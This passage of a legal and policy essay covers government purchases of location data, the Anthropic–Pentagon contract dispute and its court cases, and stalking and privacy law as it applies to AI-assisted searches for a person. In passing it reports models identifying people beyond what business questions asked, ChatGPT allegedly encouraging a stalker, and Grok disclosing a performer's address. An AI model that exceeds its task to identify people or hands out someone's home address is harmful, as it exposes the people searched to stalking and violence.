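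A panel of senior advisers questioned this approach in a January 2022 report to the Director of National Intelligence, whose office published a declassified version in June 2023. The panel found that commercial data now covers nearly everyone and includes sensitive details that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if at all. For example, location records could identify everyone who attended a protest. It added that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had the same effect without government involvement.

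The advisers considered the data valuable for intelligence work, so they did not recommend a ban. They urged the agencies to catalog what they were buying and to write stricter rules for sensitive material. The first recommendation suggests that the agencies did not know everything they had bought, which would make it hard to control how their staff used it.

### What each side wanted

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for the Pentagon, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous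 warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses".

Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In the InferLink benchmark, models similarly identified people while answering business questions that did not ask them to.

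Amodei (2026) made the objection to purchased data explicit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He wrote that AI can turn "this scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

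The Swiss experiment supports part of this claim, but its agent named fewer than half of the participants and worked from simulated traces, so "any person's life" goes further than the published evidence. An intelligence agency might do better than the Swiss team because it also has records that the public cannot see. Even a 5 percent success rate would identify five million people in a file of 100 million phones.

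In reply, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. Whether this addresses Anthropic's concern depends on what "mass surveillance" means. If the term covers only what the law forbids, a promise to obey the law is enough to rule it out. But Amodei was worried about analysis of purchased data, which the government considers legal, and permission for all lawful uses would allow that analysis.

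News reports suggest that the talks failed on this point. Axios reported that Michael's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data bought from brokers, including Americans' locations, browsing and finances. In an internal message that The Information published on 4 March, Amodei similarly wrote that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". The message gives only one side's account and was written on a difficult day. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologized for its tone and called it an out-of-date assessment, but he did not mention the disputed phrase.

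### The supply-chain designation

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei objected that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused the demand but offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

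On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said he had no authority to impose that ban. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

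Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, and that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the two restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

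Michael wrote in the memo that the risk Anthropic posed rose when the company insisted during negotiations on limits beyond those in the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement and published some of the contract's language the next day. The department could use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". In intelligence work, the department would handle private information in accordance with the Fourth Amendment, the foreign intelligence laws and its own directives. The contract also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only to the extent that those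 laws and directives did, so an agency could analyze purchased phone locations if they allowed it.

Critics quickly noticed this, and OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March. The amended contract bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without another contract change.

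The new wording addresses the kind of data Amodei was worried about, so it is hard to see why the Pentagon could not have reached a similar agreement with Anthropic. One possible reason is that the clause begins by tying the limit to applicable laws. The Pentagon could describe it as explaining what the law already requires, while Anthropic wanted a restriction that would apply even where the law did not.

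The department could also read several words in the clause narrowly. Suppose an analyst asks for patterns in a million phone traces near military bases, and the model identifies Joan along the way. The department could say that nobody had deliberately tracked her. It could also argue that a file of device codes is not "identifiable" information, although the Swiss team's agent put names to such codes. A stricter clause would cover data that the department could reasonably link to a person, even if it had not yet done so.

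OpenAI also said it would run the models on cloud servers with its own safety systems, and that employees with security clearances would be involved. These measures could matter more than the wording. Under its own arrangement, Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions.

### Opposite results in two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The older one, section 3252 of the military procurement laws, allows the department to exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) stresses in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that the designations under the two statutes are separate.

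Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the section 3252 designation in March and set it aside on 27 August. She found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. She accepted that the department may choose its AI suppliers, but concluded that Hegseth had exceeded the statute and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it.

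The D.C. Circuit first refused to suspend the 2018-act designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges gave more weight to the military's choice of suppliers during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. On 25 September, they upheld the designation two to one.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the difference between the statutes. Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 act to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it trained each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon could not use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the act was aimed at subversion and deceit, and Anthropic had stated its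 restrictions openly.

Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings could be right on that question. The courts' conclusions about free speech are harder to reconcile. According to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas relied on the order of events. The Pentagon had tolerated Amodei's public advocacy for years, kept negotiating after he published a long essay on AI abuses in January, and acted only when he refused a contract term. That is good evidence that the refusal started the dispute. But Michael's own memo also lists the company's hostility in the press as a factor that increased the risk, which supports Lin.

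Both cases concern how the Pentagon may treat a supplier. Neither judge had to decide whether the government may buy Americans' phone locations or have a model analyze them, so Joan would have no more privacy protection if Anthropic won both.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 act remains in force.

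The Pentagon has meanwhile replaced Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the migration in September, and *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported in early October that the military had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The military had relied on Claude to analyze intelligence in a system called Maven, which now uses other models.

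The rest of the government has not entirely cut ties with Anthropic. Lin's order cites reports from the spring that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was divided over the company in September. Anthropic has also committed $150 million to a federal science program.

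### Should a supplier set the limit?

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can rewrite a statute, but neither can remove Amodei. If suppliers may decide which lawful operations the government conducts, another supplier might forbid investigations of tax evasion or of a political movement it favors. A commander also cannot plan an operation around software whose maker may reinterpret a vague phrase halfway through. The America First Policy Institute makes this second point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), criticizing Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty.

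Anthropic can answer that it sought only the freedom not to sell a particular service, not power over the government. The Pentagon could buy that service elsewhere. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. "Lawful" is also a weak standard for an activity Congress has never considered. No elected body decided that agencies should use AI agents to analyze purchased records of millions of Americans' movements, and if the practice is legal, that is because older laws do not mention it.

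The argument about needing quick decisions is much stronger for weapons than for purchased data. A missile crew may have only seconds to act, but an analyst who wants to search a broker's file of American phones can wait for a lawyer or a judge. The Defense Intelligence Agency already required special permission for such searches, apparently without serious trouble. On surveillance, the Pentagon's main remaining argument is therefore about who should decide.

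That argument shows that contract terms are a poor substitute for legislation. Anthropic's restriction lasted only until the Pentagon changed suppliers. The company could not check whether the military obeyed it, and Joan could not have sued over a breach of a contract she had probably never seen. But the argument does not show that a supplier must drop its terms or be treated as a security threat. Henderson worried that the next supplier would face the same choice, and *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry group CCIA, also objects to the uncertainty for other contractors. Companies that fear the designation may also keep quiet about technical limits that the military needs to know about.

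### Congress and the data-broker exception

Congress could settle the matter for every supplier by passing a law. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, first introduced in 2021, would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying phone locations and certain other personal records from brokers without a court order. The House of Representatives passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, with support from both parties. The bill expired at the end of that Congress without a Senate vote and has not become law since.

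The Biden administration opposed the bill, partly because foreign governments and private companies could have continued to buy data that American agencies could not. The bill makes more sense as a limit on the government, which, unlike an advertiser, can arrest Joan or put her on a watch list, than as a way to keep the data out of dangerous hands. Congress could also answer the objection by restricting brokers' sales to all buyers.

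Supporters have tried to attach the purchase ban to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, because Congress rarely lets a major intelligence law expire. Section 702 lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The government also obtains messages Americans send to those foreigners, and can search for them without a warrant. In April 2024, a House amendment to require warrants for such searches failed in a 212–212 tie, and Congress renewed the law for two years.

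After a brief extension past April 2026, the law lapsed on 12 June. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection has continued because a special court approves the program a year at a time and did so in March. In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wanted to restore it before the newly elected Congress takes office.

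The proposal is to add the renewal to the annual defense bill. Opponents want to wait, and Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects the new Democratic majority to be more willing to reform the program. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defense bill.

Section 702 and the purchase of data are legally separate issues, despite their shared politics. Section 702 concerns messages that the government compels companies to provide. Neither a warrant rule for searching those messages nor the program's expiration would prevent an agency from buying Joan's phone locations; only a provision about purchases would.

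### Does *Chatrie* undermine the purchase argument?

*Chatrie*, which held that obtaining two hours of phone locations from Google was a search, weakens one part of the government's case for buying such data. Agencies have said that people consent to sharing when they accept an app's terms. That argument is hard to maintain under Justice Kagan's test for sharing, because Joan only wanted a weather forecast and had probably never heard of Venntel.

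The government can still argue that the broker sells its data voluntarily, whereas Google handed over Chatrie's data under a warrant. Under *Jacobsen*, an official does not conduct a search merely by looking at what a private person has already examined and chosen to share. A court that focuses on the seller's choice could therefore accept *Chatrie* in full and still allow the purchase.

Joan's lawyer would argue that the privacy at stake is Joan's, not the broker's. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room because the right belonged to the guest. Likewise, if Joan has a reasonable expectation of privacy in her phone's location data, a broker's willingness to sell the data should not remove it. The comparison is imperfect because the broker owns a copy of the file and has already used it, whereas the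 clerk had no right to search the room. But if buying data removes the need for a warrant, police who need one to demand a company's records could buy them instead.

That argument is more persuasive than the government's, but a court would have to extend *Chatrie* to accept it. Justice Gorsuch's reasoning might not help, because he relied on Google's promise that the data belonged to the user, and an app's terms may include no such promise. The government would also point out that a file sold on the open market is less private than one Google keeps to itself.

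Joan may never get the chance to argue any of this. Brokers do not tell people which agencies have bought their data, and an intelligence analyst who reads her movement history may never use it in court. Courts are most likely to consider these arguments in a criminal case where prosecutors reveal that they bought the defendant's location data, but prosecutors can avoid that by finding other evidence.

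## People harmed by assembled location records, and their claims under US law

Joan Tillery would probably never find out that an agency had bought her phone's locations, or that a former partner had looked her up. Other cases came to light because someone was harmed. A stalker killed Amy Boyer in 1999 after an online broker sold him the address of her workplace. In 2021, a Catholic news site used phone-location data to expose a priest, Jeffrey Burrill. In 2025, a gunman shot four people at the homes of two Minnesota legislators, and police found a list of people-search websites in his car.

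AI agents had no known part in these three cases. The first two happened before such agents existed, and the charging documents in the third describe notebooks and ordinary websites. The cases show that a little location information can be enough to do serious harm. Any claims the victims have against private people must rest on law other than the Fourth Amendment, which does not restrain private people.

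### Amy Boyer's workplace

Liam Youens placed his first order with Docusearch, an internet investigation service, on 29 July 1999. He paid $20 and asked for the birth date of Amy Boyer, who, like him, lived in New Hampshire. The company sent the birth dates of several Amy Boyers, but not hers. Youens then supplied her home address and asked if it would improve the results.

Over the next six weeks Youens bought Boyer's Social Security number for $45, her home address for $30, and her work address for $109, which brought his total spending to $204. Docusearch at first failed to find the work address and refunded him. A subcontractor then telephoned Boyer, lied about her own identity and the reason for the call, and got the address. Docusearch passed it to Youens on 8 September. On 15 October he drove there, shot Boyer as she left work, and killed himself.

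This account comes from Dalianis (2003), in *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch*, an opinion for the New Hampshire Supreme Court. Remsburg, Boyer's mother, had sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. That court found the facts undisputed but the state law unclear, so it asked the state Supreme Court whether someone who sells information owes any duty to the person the information is about.

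People ordinarily have no duty to protect others from a stranger's crimes, because they may assume that everyone will obey the law. An exception applies to those whose own conduct creates an unreasonable risk of crime. Dalianis applied it to investigators and information brokers, reasoning that stalkers are known to use them and that identity thieves exploit Social Security numbers. She concluded that a seller must take reasonable care before disclosing someone's personal information, especially when the seller does not know the client or the client's purpose.

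The ruling established a duty but did not decide whether Docusearch had breached it or caused Boyer's death. On causation, Remsburg could point out that Youens had known Boyer's home address since July but killed her at the workplace he had paid to find. Docusearch could answer that he might otherwise have followed her from home to work.

### A year of signals from a priest's phone

Burrill was the top administrator of the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops. He resigned on 20 July 2021, just before the news site The Pillar reported that a phone linked to him had sent signals from Grindr, a dating app popular with gay men. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) quotes a statement from the conference's president that Burrill had stepped down to avoid becoming a distraction.

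The data covered two periods of 26 weeks, the first in 2018 and the second in 2019 and 2020. According to *Top U.S. Catholic Church official resigns*, The Pillar obtained the data from an unnamed vendor and did not say whether it had paid for the data or received it from someone else. The site hired a consulting firm, which authenticated the data.

The Pillar connected the phone to Burrill much as the Swiss team's agent connected its traces to people. During parts of those years, the phone appeared almost daily at the conference's office and at a residence the conference owned. It also appeared at the conference's meetings in other cities, which would have ruled out most neighbors and many colleagues. Once The Pillar had matched the phone to Burrill, it could see where else he had gone, including gay bars and private homes.

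A location signal shows where a phone was, but not what its owner did there. Burrill's lawsuit against Grindr, however, confirms that he used the app. Melnick (2024), in *A priest sues Grindr after he was outed, his lawsuit says*, reports that Burrill claims nothing warned him in 2017 that outsiders could get his data, and that he would never have downloaded the app if he had been warned. He blames Grindr for the loss of his job and damage to his reputation.

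Grindr says the suit mischaracterizes its practices. Metro Weekly's *Grindr Sued by Catholic Priest for Alleged Privacy Breach* (2024) reports the company's suggestion that the data might have come from mobile carriers or other network providers, location brokers, or Grindr's past and present advertising partners and companies further down the chain. Even if Grindr is wrong about its own role, Burrill has to prove which company released the data, and the one organization that could say where it got the file has chosen not to.

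### The notebooks in Minnesota

On 14 June 2025, Vance Boelter killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state representative and former speaker of the House, and her husband Mark at their home. He also shot State Senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette at theirs, and both survived. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder* reports that he pleaded guilty to all six federal counts, including two of stalking, in June 2026. The next month, a judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years, according to WTOP News' *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman sentenced to life* (2026).

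Officers had found several notebooks in the SUV he abandoned. According to an FBI agent's affidavit filed the day after the shootings, the notebooks contained the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's home address beside her name. One notebook also listed 11 people-search services, which combine information from many sources and show a person's address, phone number and relatives.

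EPIC (2025) writes that court documents show Boelter used such sites to find the legislators' addresses. But the affidavit passage quoted by The Record says only that his preparations included "identifying several websites" on which people can search for home addresses and the names of family members. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that it was unclear whether he had used them. He could also have found the addresses elsewhere, since Hortman's campaign website had listed hers and Hoffman's legislative page had listed his.

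The list is still strong evidence that he thought these services were useful for his plan, and a data-broker expert told The Record that the evidence he used them was "overwhelming". But the list doesn't show that the Hortmans would have been safe without them, because the campaign page would have stayed online even if every people-search site had been shut down.

### Recent prosecutions involving AI

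Several prosecutions from 2025 and 2026 involve both stalking and AI, but the available records don't show a model finding the victim in any of them.

Brett Dadig's case comes closest to one in which an AI system helped a stalker locate a victim. The indictment alleges that he harassed 11 women in more than five states and treated ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend". According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says*, the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to visit more gyms to meet women, which is general advice rather than help in locating a particular woman. Some of his victims moved house because of the harassment. Dadig pleaded guilty in March 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1506*.

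In another case, James Florence allegedly used AI to spread information he already had about a woman's location. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* reports that he put her personal information into public chatbots, where strangers could get it, and had also posted her home address and details of her job on a forum.

A Florida man told ChatGPT which places his former girlfriend often went, rather than asking it to find them, and then described in detail a plan to kill her, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a *USA Today* report. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him in May 2026. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

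There may be no proven case partly because of what investigators look for and what prosecutors choose to write down. A killer's notebook is easy to photograph for an affidavit, but a chat in which a model returned an address may sit in an account nobody has searched. CyberScoop reported that Grok has already given out a performer's legal name and address, so a model can help with an attack, even though no such attack has been documented.

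### How the harms differ

Someone who wants to attack a person needs only one place the victim reliably goes and a rough idea of when they will be there. In Boyer's case, the workplace was enough. Exposing someone's health, faith or sexuality usually takes information about their visits to other places. The home and office in Burrill's data served mainly to identify him, and the harm came from the record of where else he went. One visit to a clinic might be as damaging as 50. A person in physical danger can sometimes move or change jobs, but a person whose private life has been exposed can't undo what an employer or congregation has learned. The FTC's settlements with brokers restrict sales of data about sensitive places, but they would not have compensated someone in Burrill's position.

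Location records can also harm people whom nobody has looked up. If Joan believes that cameras and phone data could later show who attended a demonstration, she may stay at home. This effect is hard to measure because people who stay away leave no record of why. It is also hard to sue over. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people challenged the Army's surveillance of lawful political activity, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that a subjective "chill" alone did not give them standing to sue. They needed to show a specific harm, present or threatened.

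Misidentification can harm people who may have no connection to the search. Docusearch first gave Youens, who later murdered Boyer, the birth dates of several other women with the same name. An AI agent working through a large file could make many such errors.

Victims of a bad match can sue in federal court only if it caused them concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had marked thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their first and last names resembled those on a government list. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims by 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses. It rejected claims by another 6,332 whose misleading files had stayed inside the company. Under that reasoning, a man whom an agent wrongly linked to Joan's phone might have no federal claim until somebody else received the result, when it might be too late to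 prevent the harm.

### Intrusion upon seclusion and its public-place limit

Intrusion upon seclusion is the tort that best fits unwanted searching. A person commits it by intentionally intruding on someone's solitude or private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The intruder can be liable without publishing anything. Private individuals can be sued for it, so Joan could bring a claim against her former partner.

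She would have difficulty showing that he intruded on something private. Under the usual rule, watching a person on a public street is not an intrusion, and neither is reading a public record about her. This is a form of the public-observation doctrine that protects private searchers as well as the police.

In *Remsburg*, Dalianis held that Boyer could reasonably expect her Social Security number to remain private, even though many organizations had it, so a jury could consider an intrusion claim over its sale. She rejected the same claim for Boyer's work address, quoting an older Louisiana case that described where people live and work as "exposures which we all must suffer". It made no difference that the caller had tricked Boyer into revealing the address, because members of the public could see her going to work.

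The result is uncomfortable because this tort protected Boyer's Social Security number but not her work address, which Youens used to find her. The reasoning also leaves the locations of a person's home and workplace unprotected.

Other claims partly made up for this. The deceitful phone call could violate New Hampshire's consumer protection act, and the court let an injured person sue under it without having bought anything. More importantly, the duty of care depended on whether the seller should have foreseen a crime, not on whether the address was secret. A victim whose address is in a public directory may therefore have a better claim in negligence than in privacy.

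*Nader v. General Motors* (1970) left some room for privacy claims about conduct in public. Ralph Nader had written a book attacking the safety of General Motors' cars. He alleged that the company's agents questioned his acquaintances about his politics and sex life, followed him in public for an unreasonable time, sent women to proposition him, made threatening calls and tapped his phone. General Motors asked New York's highest court to reject two of his privacy claims before trial, and the court applied District of Columbia law.

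Chief Judge Fuld wrote that gathering information about someone invades their privacy only if the information is confidential and the method is unreasonably intrusive. Nader therefore had no privacy claim over the interviews, since he had already revealed to his acquaintances whatever they knew. The wiretap, if proved, was plainly an invasion.

On the harder question of public surveillance, Fuld said that a person does not "automatically make public everything he does" by being in a public place, and that surveillance can be so "overzealous" that the victim can sue. An agent had allegedly followed Nader into a bank and got close enough to see the denominations of the bills he was withdrawing. Fuld thought Nader could sue over this unless he had let any casual observer see the bills. General Motors later settled for $425,000, so no jury decided whether the agent had come too close.

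Judge Breitel agreed with the result but objected to examining each allegation separately. If General Motors had planned to silence a critic, he reasoned, the acts might be connected, and a trial should consider them together. His approach partly resembles the mosaic theory, though he focused on what the combined acts revealed about the company's motive, not about Nader's life.

Joan would want a court to follow Breitel. Under Fuld's reasoning, a former partner who reads her posts and race results learns only what she or others have already made public, and an agent that reads them for him gives him no closer a view than a casual observer would have. Her case would be stronger if he had also followed her to the church hall or obtained a private photograph by deceit, because a court could then find his methods intrusive.

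### What counts as stalking

Federal stalking law, in section 2261A of the criminal code, applies whether or not the victim's location was secret. For stalking by mail, phone or internet, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put the person under surveillance for one of those purposes. They must also prove a course of conduct, which means at least two acts with a continuing purpose. The conduct must put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or must cause or be reasonably expected to cause substantial emotional distress. Another part of the statute covers people who travel across state lines with the same intent.

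Boelter's plea covers these elements. The Justice Department cited his use of the internet and GPS navigation, his intent to kill and intimidate, and the victims' reasonable fear. But a defendant need not go near the victim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images* (2026) describes a case based on online posts and emotional distress. The basic offense carries up to five years in prison, as the department's *Commerce Township Man Pleads Guilty* notes in a similar case. The maximum is higher if the victim is badly hurt or dies.

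If Joan's former partner asks a chatbot once where she lives, he has probably not committed this crime, even if the answer frightens her. If he asks every week, sends her messages about her evenings and waits outside the hall, a prosecutor can point to a pattern of conduct. Using a chatbot may also make intent easier to prove than using a paper directory would, because people tell chatbots why they want something. One officer saw signs of rehearsal and planning in the Florida man's messages.

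The statute leaves some victims without help because prosecutors decide whether to bring a case, and courts have generally refused to let victims sue under it. Joan could ask a state court for a protective order, but she would first have to know who was looking for her. In Boyer's case, Youens reached her before any court had a reason to act.

### Daniel's Law and the right to publish an address

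New Jersey tries to prevent attacks on judges, prosecutors and police officers by letting them and their immediate families require a business to stop disclosing their home addresses and unpublished telephone numbers. The state passed this measure, Daniel's Law, after a disgruntled lawyer killed Daniel Anderl, the son of federal judge Esther Salas, at the family's home in 2020 and wounded her husband. According to the law firm Klein Moynihan, the business has ten days to comply, and a 2023 amendment lets third parties bring claims on behalf of the people covered.

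Atlas Data Privacy used that amendment to sue many data brokers. The law sets damages of at least $1,000 for each violation, so a company that ignored requests from 1,000 people could owe $1 million even if no one proved an injury. Brokers therefore have a strong reason both to comply with the law and to fight it.

The companies sued under Daniel's Law argue that it violates the First Amendment by punishing true statements because of their content. They want the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which few speech restrictions survive, according to EPIC (2025), which filed a brief supporting the law. New Jersey responds in its brief in *Atlas Data Privacy v. We Inform* (2025) that laws protecting privacy at home have long coexisted with free speech, and that Daniel's Law is content neutral and in most applications affects only commercial speech.

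A federal district judge upheld Daniel's Law on its face (that is, he found it not invalid in general) after reading it to impose liability only on negligent companies. The brokers complained that he had effectively rewritten it (Maher, 2025, *NJ Judicial Privacy Law Is Unconstitutional, 3rd Circ. Told*). The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighboring states, heard argument on 8 July 2025 (Collins, 2025, *Argument on Daniel's Law Centers on the Challenge of Balancing Privacy Concerns*).

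In April 2026 the district court went further and upheld the law as applied to fundraising organizations, while accepting that it regulated political speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026). The case involved a company that serves Democratic campaigns. An address on a donor list can support political activity and also lead a gunman to a judge, so a court cannot avoid the conflict between speech and safety by treating all address data as advertising.

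Charles Kratovil, a New Jersey reporter, had a better free-speech argument than the brokers. He had found that the official in charge of New Brunswick's police was registered to vote in Cape May, a long drive away, and wanted to publish the address. In *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), the state's supreme court upheld the law as applied to him, so he could name the town but not publish the exact address. That compromise is sensible in his case because his story was about how far away the official lived. It would work less well for a story about a particular house, such as one an official acquired through a contractor's favor.

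The law also leaves out most people in danger. A separate federal statute protects federal judges, but Joan has no comparable right to make a directory remove her. Many states offer survivors of domestic violence or stalking a substitute address for official records. This mainly helps people who enroll after they move and before their new address spreads. Bloomberg Law's list of the people Daniel's Law covers does not include legislators, so the same law in Minnesota would not have covered Hortman either.

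Removing an address gives less protection when a searcher can infer it. If every directory deleted Joan's entry, an agent could still look for her home using the bus stop, the street in her bicycle photograph and the race results. Daniel's Law targets businesses that disclose an address they hold. The broker litigation does not address whether the law would cover a company whose model deduces where a judge lives and tells one user.

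### If a chatbot supplies the address

Suppose Joan's former partner asks an assistant where she lives, gets the right answer and attacks her. He is responsible for the attack, but Joan's lawyer would want to know whether the company that runs the assistant is liable too. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of responsibility for agents under the federal hacking law. According to Techdirt, the court treated a person, not the software, as the one who accesses a computer, which leaves open which person that is.

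*Remsburg* is the best starting point for a claim against an AI company. Dalianis thought the duty of care especially clear when an investigator knows neither the client nor the client's purpose, and an AI assistant is usually in that position with its user. However, her decision binds only New Hampshire courts, and it concerned investigators who sold information about one woman to one customer. Docusearch also used deceit. An AI company could argue that its product only read a public page, as a search engine does, and that the company cannot question every user who wants an address.

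That defense is weaker if the user keeps asking. Youens placed orders about the same woman for six weeks, and an attentive seller might have wondered why. A company that monitors accounts could notice a similar series of requests, so a court might ask whether it should have stopped answering at some point, even if it had no reason to refuse the first request.

The company would also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provided. Lawfare points out that this defense is harder to use when a platform's own model writes the answer. The company can say that a directory provided Joan's address if the assistant copied it from there, but if the assistant worked out her street from several posts and a photograph, no other page contains that conclusion. Aggregation, which barely affects Joan's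 intrusion claim, could therefore help her overcome this defense.

Courts have only begun to decide such questions, and mostly about other uses of AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes a 2024 ruling that a platform keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses AI to moderate content, and other cases in which a platform might lose it by using AI to improve advertisements. A plaintiff who defeats the Section 230 defense can still lose on other grounds. In *Bouck v. Meta*, one of the advertising cases, the court rejected the defense in March 2026 because Meta's AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of ads, but it dismissed the case a few months later. Federal securities law barred the claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

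One obstacle is that a chatbot may not legally count as a product. Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defective design, but it traditionally does not cover services. National Law Review reports that a court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated a chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, while OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". Joan could argue that the lack of any limit on residential searches is a design defect. The company would reply that she is complaining about the content of one answer.

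Free speech is another possible defense. The same court allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected, according to National Law Review. Even if a court protected the output, Joan could argue that telling a stalker where she sleeps is very different from publishing an opinion.

Pending suits against OpenAI may settle what a company owes people who never used its product. In one, the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman blame the company's chatbot for feeding delusions that led to her killing (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*). In another, about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT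 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

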